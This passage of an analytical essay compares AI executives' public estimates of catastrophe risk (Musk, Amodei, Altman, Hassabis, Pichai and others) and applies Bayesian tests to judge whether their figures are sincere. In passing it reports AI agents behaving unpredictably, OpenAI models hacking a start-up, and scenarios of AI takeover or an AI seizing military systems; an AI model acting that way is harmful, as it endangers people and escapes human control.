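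Amodei can also affect the outcome he is forecasting, which is unusual among forecasters. When he estimates the chance that AI companies behave responsibly, he is partly predicting his own behavior, and a prediction of failure might sound like an excuse. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* describes human agency as central to his answer. He wanted viewers to ask what people could do, and a flat percentage encourages them to wait for the result instead.

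Some evidence suggests that this preference was real. Amodei had told VandeHei a year earlier that he hated the term p(doom), and in February he had spoken to Douthat about good and bad endings, so he didn't invent the objection when Cooper asked him an awkward question. He also didn't use it to sound reassuring, since he was publicly calling for a slowdown and acknowledging that humanity could lose control of AI.

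Still, he had hated the term in 2025 and answered anyway. His argument supports giving the risk on each path as well as the total, not withholding both. A doctor can estimate a smoker's risk of lung cancer if he quits and if he doesn't, and also how likely he is to quit. It is reasonable to estimate that last probability even though the smoker can change it.

Amodei left out q, the part of his forecast that should respond most quickly to the news. He told Cooper that Altman and Musk had backed his proposal, which should make the right path more likely, but that recent incidents in which AI agents behaved unpredictably were a reason for more caution. If he had given a number, whether 25% again, 15% or 35%, listeners would have known whether he thought the good news outweighed the bad. Without one, he could explain either a cheerful or a frightened tone in 2027 by saying that the world had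 moved to the right or the wrong path, and neither explanation would conflict with anything he said on CNN.

Suspicious listeners will also notice that a 25% chance of disaster is an awkward figure for a chief executive to repeat just before his company sells shares. We can't tell from the interview whether that influenced him, because he could have given Cooper the same answer whether he had sincerely come to dislike single numbers or his lawyers had told him to avoid them.

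### What would continue the series

Amodei could continue the series by giving his current probability for the event he described in 2023, a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI systems or by people misusing them. A deadline would make his answer much more useful in future, but he gave none in 2023, so he would have to answer both with and without one to allow a fair comparison. Similarly, when statistical offices change how they measure inflation, they often publish the old and new measures side by side for a while so that nobody mistakes the change of method for a change in prices.

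If he prefers to keep his two paths, he would have to give q, a and b, and describe the right path clearly enough for other people to recognize it. He could define it as one on which the leading companies in democratic countries have agreed to enforceable limits on the pace of development by the end of 2027. "The industry works together" is too vague, because the companies could sign a statement of principles and keep racing.

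Suppose Amodei then said that he gave this a 60% chance, with a 3% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 30% if it doesn't. His total would be about 14%. If a year later he lowered the 60% to 40% and kept the other two numbers the same, his total would rise to about 19%. Readers could tell that he had lost confidence in the other companies and governments but had not changed his view of the technology, which they could not tell from the single figures he gave from 2023 to 2025.

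## Other company leaders: figures given and figures refused

Apart from Amodei, Elon Musk is the only company leader who has publicly given enough percentages to form a series. Some founders and researchers have given a figure once, often a very wide range. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Google have all avoided percentages. The table lists their answers by date, with each person's job at the time, and a separate table after it lists Musk's.

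| Speaker | Role at the time | Date | Answer | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | One year after human-level AI | Written answers on LessWrong |
| Emmett Shear | Former chief executive of Twitch | Mid-2023 | 5% to 50% | "Doom", undefined | None | Podcast |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | "Doom", undefined | None | Hard Fork podcast |
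| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None | Press report |
| Emad Mostaque | Former chief executive of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe out humanity | "Undefined" | Post on X |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and Alphabet | June 2025 | Underlying risk "pretty high" | "Doom", undefined | None | Lex Fridman's podcast |
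| Ben Mann | Co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | 0% to 10% | Extinction or an extremely bad outcome | None | Lenny's Podcast |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025 | "Big enough to take seriously" | "Doom", undefined | None | MD Meets podcast |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | Reporter on Capitol Hill |
| Lila Ibrahim | Senior executive at Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Not zero | Human extinction | None | Press report |
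| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment research at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Post on X |

### Elon Musk's figures

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, according to a review of company statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In September 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero".

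By March 2024 Musk was giving percentages. At the Abundance Summit, a business conference, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Musk therefore took his range at least partly from Hinton, and anyone who averages their figures counts Hinton's opinion twice. Windows Central gave Musk's estimate as 20% and treated it as conservative compared with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gives 99.999999%.

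That September, Musk predicted on the All-In podcast an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% risk of "human annihilation" (Business Insider, *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans*, 2024). A month later he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, but that there was a chance, "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". His company xAI was reportedly seeking investment at the time, at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024).

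In March 2025 Musk gave his only percentage with a deadline. Senator Ted Cruz asked him on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* quotes his reply as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years". That answer covers a wide range of risk, since a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 20% chance over five years is more than 4% a year.

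In 2025, at a fan event called X Takeover, Elon Musk said the future was "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". He gave 10% for a bad outcome "like Terminator", according to the automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*.

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded Musk of his 10% to 20% estimate, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that there was still some risk ("It's not zero"), but that he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop AI. She then asked whether he still thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answered that in the long run we are all dead, and went on to talk about the heat death of the universe.

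Musk did not repeat the figure or withdraw it. But IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reported that he had "maintained" the 10% to 20%, and said in its headline that he accepted a 20% chance. The summary published with the transcript makes the same error, crediting the range to Musk at one minute and 53 seconds, when Minton Beddoes first asks him about it. Anyone who relied on these reports would record a steady belief on a day when Musk declined to state one. His cheerfulness doesn't reveal his estimate either, because someone could choose to be optimistic at 2% or at 20%.

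Musk was much clearer when Minton Beddoes asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years. He said it was unlikely and compared people with chimpanzees. He thus thinks an AI takeover, as Paul Christiano defines it, is more likely than not within that time. He doesn't include it in his risk figure, because he expects such a future to bring "amazing abundance".

In September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, Cruz said on the talk show The View that Musk had once told him the probability of AI wiping out humanity was between 10% and 20%. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated their conversation to January. But the deadline it quotes, "5 to 10 years", matches the interview that The Singju Post (2025) records as premiering on 17 March 2025. TMZ's readers would therefore think Musk had renewed his estimate in 2026 and start counting the five to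 ten years too late.

Musk himself avoided almost the same question that autumn. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, someone asked him whether we would all be dead within ten years. Cumhuriyet, a Turkish newspaper, reports that he said he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we would all die one day anyway. But elsewhere in the conversation he warned that the risks would grow without more safety measures, and gave the example of an AI that takes over military systems and orders the launch of a nuclear weapon.

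On 23 September Musk gave a percentage to the finance channel of Chinese state television, which published the interview in Chinese (央视财经, 2026). He said he would concentrate on the optimistic future, which he thought 90% likely, but that nobody should ignore the 10% risk of "being replaced". The interviewer had asked what a billion humanoid robots would mean for ordinary people, so a viewer could think Musk meant job losses. But he then said that AI safety was therefore very important, which suggests that he meant the replacement of humanity. If he answered in English, the translator may have chosen a milder word than he did. In Russia, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reported only a 10% chance of a negative scenario.

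| Date and occasion | Answer | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, US senators | "Above zero" | AI kills everyone | None | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | None | Windows Central (for the 20%) |
| September 2024, All-In podcast | 20% | "Human annihilation" | None | Business Insider |
| October 2024, Riyadh | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
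| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years | The Spectator |
| 2025, X Takeover | 10% | Bad outcome "like Terminator" | None | PolitiQuote |
| July 2026, The Economist | "Not zero" | Killer robots end humanity | None | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Autumn 2026, All-In Summit | A joke | Everyone dies | Ten years | Cumhuriyet |
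| September 2026, Chinese state television | 10% | Humans "being replaced" | None | 央视财经 |

Musk's percentages stayed between 10% and 20% for two and a half years, but he was not always talking about the same event. In September 2024 he gave a 20% chance of annihilation, and in October he gave a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. Annihilation is one way for AI to go bad, so his October estimate should have been at least 20%, and only the top of his range is consistent with that. He was probably speaking loosely.

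The missing deadlines matter less for him than for most speakers because he expects the dangerous technology so soon. In Riyadh he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person can do within a year or two, and as much as all people combined about three years after that. Someone who expects this might reasonably put nearly all of the danger in the next decade. If he does, his figures with and without a deadline would be almost equal.

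One popular online list gives Musk's estimate as up to 30%, without a date. The news article it cites has 20% in the headline, and none of his statements above goes higher than 20%, so the 30% doesn't belong in his series unless somebody finds the original remark. The 10% he gave in China doesn't show that he had become more hopeful, because it was within his earlier range and he had also given 10% at X Takeover the year before.

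His statements about policy did change between July and September. In July he told Minton Beddoes that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that on 12 September he wrote "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's call for a slower pace. MyJoyOnline reports that The Economist recorded its interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a start-up, so the news may have alarmed him. But slowing down isn't the same as stopping, and he could have held both opinions all along. If he had given a probability for the same event in both July and September, listeners would know whether the hack had changed his estimate.

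### Figures from founders and researchers

Shane Legg's figure is much older than the others. In May 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, he answered questions in writing for LessWrong, including one about the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. He replied that extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years were very different questions. For the one-year case, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The If Anyone Builds It page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, also quotes his remark that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

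Legg's range is very wide, but the question he answered is clearer than almost any that executives have answered since. He was asked for the probability of extinction within a year of human-level AI existing. The online list that puts Musk at up to 30% wrongly dates Legg's answer to 23 May 2025, apparently because somebody looked up the old page that day. Its readers would think that Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist had recently reconsidered the risk and still could not give a range narrower than a factor of ten.

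Lists can also mislead readers about a speaker's job. They describe Emmett Shear as a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, a post he held for about three days in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. But he gave his estimate of 5% to 50% on a podcast months earlier, shortly after leaving Twitch, the video-streaming company he co-founded. He was then an informed outsider, so his range is not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

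Emad Mostaque posted "My P(doom) is 50%" in December 2024, after resigning that March as chief executive of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. He meant the chance that AI systems more capable than humans wipe us all out, "given an undefined time period". Without a defined period, his 50% could describe almost any level of annual risk. A 50% chance over 20 years is about 3.4% a year, while over a thousand years it is about 0.07%.

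Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability below 0.01% and said AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. The Future of Life Institute also quotes him calling worries about existential risk "complete B.S." An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century, a hundred times smaller than 0.01%. LeCun's two estimates are consistent, because "below 0.01%" only sets an upper limit, but someone who remembers only the percentage may greatly overestimate how worried he is.

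Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, said in July 2025 that the chance of extinction or an extremely bad outcome was between 0% and 10%. Two months later, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The outcomes they described sound similar, so they probably disagreed, but neither defined his outcome precisely enough to be sure.

Evan Hubinger, who works for both men, gave an estimate of over 10% and offered the reassurance that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His figure conflicts with Mann's, which should be at least as high because it covers other extremely bad outcomes as well as extinction. But Hubinger and Mann spoke fourteen months apart, AI improved quickly in that time, and Mann may have raised his estimate.

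Hubinger's figure is easier to reconcile with that of his chief executive, Amodei. A 25% chance that things go really badly could include a 12% chance of human extinction within a decade. However, "over 10%" is only a lower limit. It would also be true if Hubinger's estimate was 40%, and then he would be considerably more worried than Amodei was when he last gave a figure.

Jan Leike accepted an even wider range in 2023, when he co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts the exchange, in which the interviewer said his own guess was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give the same range. The interviewer supplied the numbers, as Minton Beddoes did with Musk, but they belong in a record of Leike's views because he explicitly accepted them.

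### Leaders who decline to give a number

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. Taken literally, this is a probability above 50%, though it sounds like a joke. In January 2023 he described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". We can't infer his probability from this, because people can describe a worst case that they consider extremely unlikely. Later that year, shortly before the board dismissed him, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

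In *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely observes that Altman began to play down the risk of extinction as OpenAI got closer to profitability and he got closer to power. That would be suspicious if his beliefs stayed the same. But he never gave a number in those years, so nobody can tell whether he became less worried or less willing to admit his worry.

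In October 2025 Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, asked Altman about the risk on a podcast, and Altman called it "big enough to take seriously". Nine months later he told the reporter on Capitol Hill that the odds were "very low". He could have meant both. A 1% chance of human extinction, for example, could be called very low, but it is far higher than the risk people accept when they board an airliner.

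Hassabis gives the clearest argument for refusing. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said he had no number for p(doom) because one would imply a level of precision that isn't there, but that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible. He had said much the same in February 2024, when he called the risk "worth researching really carefully". In August 2026 his colleague Lila Ibrahim, who signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside him and Legg, also said the odds of extinction were not zero but was cautious about an exact percentage (Fortune, 2026). She was equally skeptical of Musk's promised age of abundance.

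Pichai went a little further than either of them. In an interview with Fridman that Axios quoted in June 2025, he said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

His argument is easier to examine as a formula. Let u be the underlying risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if people don't respond, and r the chance that they respond well enough to prevent it. The overall probability is then

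P = u × (1 − r).

Pichai gave no figure for the underlying risk or for the chance that people will avert it. If the underlying risk is 60% and the chance of averting it is 90%, the overall risk is 6%, so a person can honestly call the underlying risk high and still be an optimist. If the chance of averting it is instead 50%, the overall risk is 30%.

He also thinks that r, the chance of an adequate response, rises with u, the underlying risk. In the simplest version the two are equal, and the overall risk is 16% when u is 20%, 25% when u is 50%, and 16% again when u is 80%. So if Pichai had given only his overall probability, listeners could not have told whether he thought the technology was fairly safe or extremely dangerous.

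But people have to notice a danger to respond to it. If AI systems seemed harmless until it was too late to stop them, u would be high and r would be low, and Pichai's optimism would be misplaced. In an April 2023 television interview that Lovely quotes, Pichai himself said the downside was that humanity at some point "loses control of the technology it's developing". The narrator then told viewers that Pichai meant control over disinformation and fake images. But at a summit in Paris in 2025, Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out.

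Other technology executives have dismissed or sidestepped the risk without giving a probability. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said more carefully that nothing he or others were working on in the next year came close to an existential risk, which is compatible with expecting a catastrophe in 2035. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and later took charge of AI at Microsoft, called the debate about existential risk a distraction.

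Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the solution was to make sure it never did. By June he said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He told the New Yorker the same year that he had never once worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Huang's statement implies a very low probability of catastrophe, while Nadella's first statement is compatible with any probability.

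### Whether a lack of precision justifies refusing

Hassabis is right that nobody can calculate the risk to within a few percentage points. In RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, Russian security consultant Alexey Lukatsky discussed Musk's figures and joked that we have no set of 100 earlier civilizations that built AGI, 17 of which died out.

A person who dislikes false precision can give a range, as Legg did in 2011, without claiming to know too much. A range also has a definite meaning as a guide to betting. Someone who puts the probability at 5% to 50% would pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, would sell it for $50 or more, and would not trade at prices in between. The gap between the two prices shows how unsure he is. If he later gave 1% or 80% for the same event, listeners would know that he had changed his mind or hadn't meant what he said.

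An executive can also give only a lower limit, such as "at least 1%." This doesn't imply that anyone has measured the risk, but it would put the speaker firmly on the opposite side of the argument from LeCun. Hassabis comes close to this when he says the risk is probably not negligible. He would only have to add how large a risk must be for him to consider it non-negligible.

An answer of "above zero" is much less informative. It rules out a probability of exactly 0%, so it contradicts only people such as the investor Marc Andreessen, whom the online lists put at 0%. It is consistent with both LeCun's one in ten thousand or less and Yampolskiy's near-certainty.

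Anybody willing to learn from evidence has to give almost any possible event a probability above zero. Under Bayes's rule, people multiply their old odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person who starts at exactly 0% would therefore have to stay there no matter what happened. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such certainty Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who once begged his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken.

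When the head of an AI company says the chance of extinction is above zero, listeners assume he considers the danger worth worrying about, because people rarely mention negligible risks, such as a meteorite hitting their house. If that impression later becomes embarrassing, he can point out that he only said the risk wasn't zero.

Altman's practical objection is that the companies must not take the risk, whatever its exact size. This is a good reason not to argue over whether the risk is 6% or 10%. It doesn't work for the difference between 6% and LeCun's figure, because someone who agreed with LeCun might think that curing diseases a few years sooner was worth the risk. Altman's argument depends on a risk of at least a few percent, and he could say he believes the risk is that high without choosing between 6% and 10%.

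Some people, like Amodei, prefer to talk about paths. *If Anyone Builds It* calls a single probability "defeatist" and warns that high figures could become self-fulfilling if everyone takes them to mean that nobody can prevent a catastrophe. Pichai could meet this objection by giving one figure for a world that reacts in time and another for a world that doesn't.

Executives may also refuse to give a figure because journalists repeat numbers for years and often drop the words around them. Interviewers have repeatedly made Musk answer for his 10% to 20%, while nobody asks Nadella whether he still stands by "a real problem". Amodei seems to have noticed this too. Lovely records that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, Amodei began to object to the term, and the interviewer remarked, "You've learned your lesson on this one."

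## What steadiness and change can show

Elon Musk has given roughly the same percentages for two and a half years, while Dario Amodei has stopped giving a figure. An admirer might see conviction in Musk's record and maturity in Amodei's, while a critic might see habit in the first and evasion in the second. To settle this, they would have to compare how often sincere speakers leave such records with how often strategic speakers do. A strategic speaker chooses a figure for its effect on listeners, whatever he believes.

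Bayes's rule turns this comparison into arithmetic:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the pattern if he is sincere ÷ chance of the pattern if he is strategic).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A pattern is evidence of sincerity only if this ratio is above 1, meaning that sincere speakers produce the pattern more often than strategic ones.

Repeating the same figure for years can be evidence against an executive's sincerity, even if most sincere executives would do it. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that an executive is sincere. She thinks 60% of sincere executives would repeat the same figure for three years, and 80% of strategic ones would. If he repeats his, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 and her odds fall to 3 to 4, a 43% chance that he is sincere. Her percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets other people see exactly where they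 disagree with her.

### Four patterns

A constant figure is weak evidence, and it probably counts slightly against the speaker's sincerity. A strategic speaker has a reason to keep his figure constant, because journalists notice contradictions, while a sincere speaker has less reason to, since AI has changed so much. Axios wrote in September 2026 that AI had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, in hacking and in speeding up AI research. But a sincere speaker who expected those leaps had already allowed for them. Amodei had predicted AI of extraordinary ability by 2026 or 2027, so progress on that schedule gave him little reason to revise his estimate. A sincere but inattentive executive who settled on 15% in 2023 may also repeat it from memory in 2026 without having thought about it since.

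An executive looks more sincere if his estimate changes after relevant events, because sincere people learn from events. But a strategic speaker also follows the news and can make the change his listeners expect. A change he announced in advance would be harder to fake. If an executive says in March that a serious escape by an AI system would add ten points to his estimate, and he adds them after an escape in June even though his company is looking for investors, he has probably told the truth.

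Outsiders may not see what changed an executive's mind. Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months in advance. So his estimate might jump in May for reasons that everyone else learns in August. A strategic speaker could also claim secret evidence, but he would look foolish if the model released in August turned out ordinary.

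The size of a change in an executive's stated probability is a poor guide to sincerity. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A sincere executive might therefore add five percentage points after hearing an alarming anecdote and only two after an event that should have doubled his estimate.

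If an executive gives different audiences different figures in the same month, in answer to the same question, that is much stronger evidence against his sincerity. If a listener thinks that 5% of sincere executives and 30% of strategic ones would do this, the behavior is one sixth as likely from a sincere executive as from a strategic one. A listener who started at even odds should then put the chance that he is sincere at about 14%.

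Yet some careful people's estimates swing from day to day. Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have both said this about themselves. One explanation, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. An executive might think of engineered viruses when speaking to biologists and new medicines when speaking to investors.

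Repeated estimates would help show whether an executive's figures change because his attention shifts or because he deliberately tailors them to his audience. Suppose he gives five figures to investors and five to policy experts within a few months, all for the same event, and every figure given to investors is lower than every figure given to experts. If the audience made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. The pattern wouldn't prove that he lied, since talking to investors might make him more hopeful, but he would have to explain it. None of the six leaders has publicly given ten comparable figures so close together.

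As Amodei's interview with CNN showed, an executive can stop giving a figure for honest or strategic reasons. Silence can be slight evidence of honesty, because an executive who believes 25%, finds that number awkward and is willing to lie could say 5% instead. But Amodei had already said 25% in public, so changing it to 5% would have invited questions, and a strategic speaker in his position might also have preferred silence.

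### Why sincere beliefs should move, but not predictably

A sincere person's estimate should move when they learn something they didn't expect. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a company released a better model. This made sense if they hadn't expected such a good model so soon. But someone who already knows that next year's model will frighten them into saying 25% should say 25% now.

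The exact rule is that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of all the figures he might give tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. He can still predict the direction of a change. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. His probability will almost certainly rise to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0%, and the two possible changes cancel out on average.

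Carlsmith's example about AI uses GPT-6, which was a hypothetical model when he wrote. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". He would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today he should say

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

His estimate has a four in five chance of rising by eight points and a one in five chance of falling by 32. He will probably become more worried, but the average of his possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, is no higher than 42%.

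The rule also limits large increases. A person should never think there is more than a 50% chance that his probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. An executive who says 10% today can give himself at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 25%, because 10 divided by 25 is 0.4.

Some people should expect to grow more worried even though they think everything will probably be fine. Carlsmith describes a man in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill him, so his chance of dying is 8%. After a mile he will see a sign if there is no waterfall. He will probably see no sign, and his chance of dying will then rise to 10%.

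If an executive thinks that very powerful AI is likely but not certain, his p(doom) should rise slightly as the technology arrives on schedule. That would justify a move from 8% to 10%, but a jump to 50% needs another explanation. Perhaps he has seen unusually alarming evidence, or perhaps he never worked out how he would feel once the danger was close.

Carlsmith thinks he made that second mistake himself. In a report published in 2021, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, which implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once they did. He soon realized that such systems would frighten him far more than that, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought beforehand that such a large increase was less than 50% likely. He wonders whether he had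 received enough bad news to justify the change, and accepts that he may simply have been wrong.

His case shows that a sudden change in a stated probability doesn't prove dishonesty. He studied the subject for a living, published his reasoning, and still changed his figure sharply without being sure that new evidence had caused it. He advises people to say "oops" when they find that an old estimate was too low, instead of defending it. If listeners treat every correction as a sign of insincerity, they give executives a reason to keep repeating figures they no longer believe.

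### A test for too much movement

Large swings back and forth are harder to explain than a single correction. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader considers someone whose estimate goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. If that person follows Bayes's rule, the chance of this is below half a percent.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

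For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to either 0% or 100%. The movement is then 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to 0% and stays there, so the movement is only 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

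Now take an executive who says 10%, 25%, 10% and 25% in four successive interviews about the same event.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 | 0.120 |
| 25% to 10% | 0.0225 | 0.0975 | −0.075 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.0675 | −0.0975 | 0.165 |

He ended less certain than he began, because 25% is closer to 50% than 10% is, so the total fall in uncertainty is negative. The excess is the movement minus the fall, or 0.0675 − (−0.0975) = 0.165. A rational forecaster's excess should be zero on average, so this executive seems to have changed his mind too much.

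But the average covers every way events might have turned out, and we see only one. Perhaps, before his first change, he was waiting for a test result with a 40% chance of raising his estimate to 25% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0%. The bad result gives an excess of 0.12 and the good result gives −0.08, which average to zero when weighted by their chances. If he got the bad result, the positive excess would not show that he had done anything wrong.

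A rational forecaster has at most a 40% chance of rising from 10% to 25%. When he falls from 25% to 10%, his probability that there will be no catastrophe rises from 75% to 90%, and the chance of that is at most 75/90, or 83%. The second rise again has at most a 40% chance. Multiplying the three gives about 13% for the whole series, so up to one rational forecaster in eight could produce it, which is too many to conclude that an executive who did so was insincere.

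Augenblick and Rabin give a threshold for a single series of forecasts that starts at 10% and continues until the outcome is known. The forecaster's total movement has to exceed 1.64 before we can reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that he is rational. The executive's movement was 0.0675, and he would need more than 70 swings of the same size to reach the threshold. Augenblick and Rabin believe the real threshold is lower, because their proof allows for extreme cases.

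Their main test is more sensitive and can combine several series, but they recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. If each change were 15 percentage points, reaching 3 would take more than 130 changes, or about 11 years for an executive who gave a new figure every month.

Random errors in the record also add excess movement on average. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at under 10%, when he had written that it was greater than 10%. Anyone who entered both versions would record a change of mind that never happened. Similarly, a compiler who alternated between the bottom and top of Amodei's old range could create the series 10%, 25%, 10%, 25%, although Amodei had given the same answer every time.

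Even with a long and accurate record, the test would measure rationality instead of sincerity. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. There is no reason to think these people were lying, and most had probably overreacted to the news. But a liar who repeats the same false number for ten years would pass, because his probability never moves and his uncertainty never falls, so his excess movement is zero.

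### Cheap talk and motives that run both ways

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. Most public p(doom) figures fit this description, because no later event will expose an executive who says 10% but believes 2%. By contrast, if he misstates his company's revenue, auditors may catch him and investors may sue.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's, but that it becomes less precise as their interests diverge. By this reasoning, a listener might take Amodei's 25% as a sign that he is among the more worried people in the industry, without relying on the difference between 25% and 15%.

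She would also need to know what he gains by overstating or understating his estimate, and the motives conflict. A high figure can make a product sound powerful and help recruit researchers who care about safety. A low figure can reassure business customers, who don't want to buy something dangerous, and regulators, who might restrict it. Axios observed that almost every version of the industry's pitch sounds suspicious.

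If a critic calls any high figure marketing and any low figure reassurance, no number an executive gives could count against his theory. To make it testable, he has to predict whether a particular speaker will raise or lower the figure for a particular audience.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media in September 2026 that AI companies benefit from making their models sound all-powerful. He said Anthropic and OpenAI needed excitement because they were spending enormous sums and preparing to sell shares. He also saw a financial motive for their calls to slow down, since they were struggling to finance and build enough data centers. He concluded that AI leaders exaggerate, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically", although he accepted that AI was dangerous and that some of their concern was legitimate. Only the strategic exaggeration would be insincere,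 because an executive who exaggerates subconsciously believes the high figure he gives.

Garrison Lovely's evidence makes it hard to believe that talk of doom is generally a way to market AI. If such talk reliably sold AI, the heads of technology giants would have a financial reason to use it. But when Lovely compiled statements by technology executives in 2024, he found that Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had explicitly said AI might end humanity. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had all played the danger down. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

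Bremmer could reply that the companies sell different things. Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI company and gains little by frightening people, while Anthropic has to persuade investors that its models are exceptionally capable. Lovely's evidence therefore weakens the idea that the whole industry uses fear as advertising more than it weakens Bremmer's narrower charge against the companies about to sell shares.

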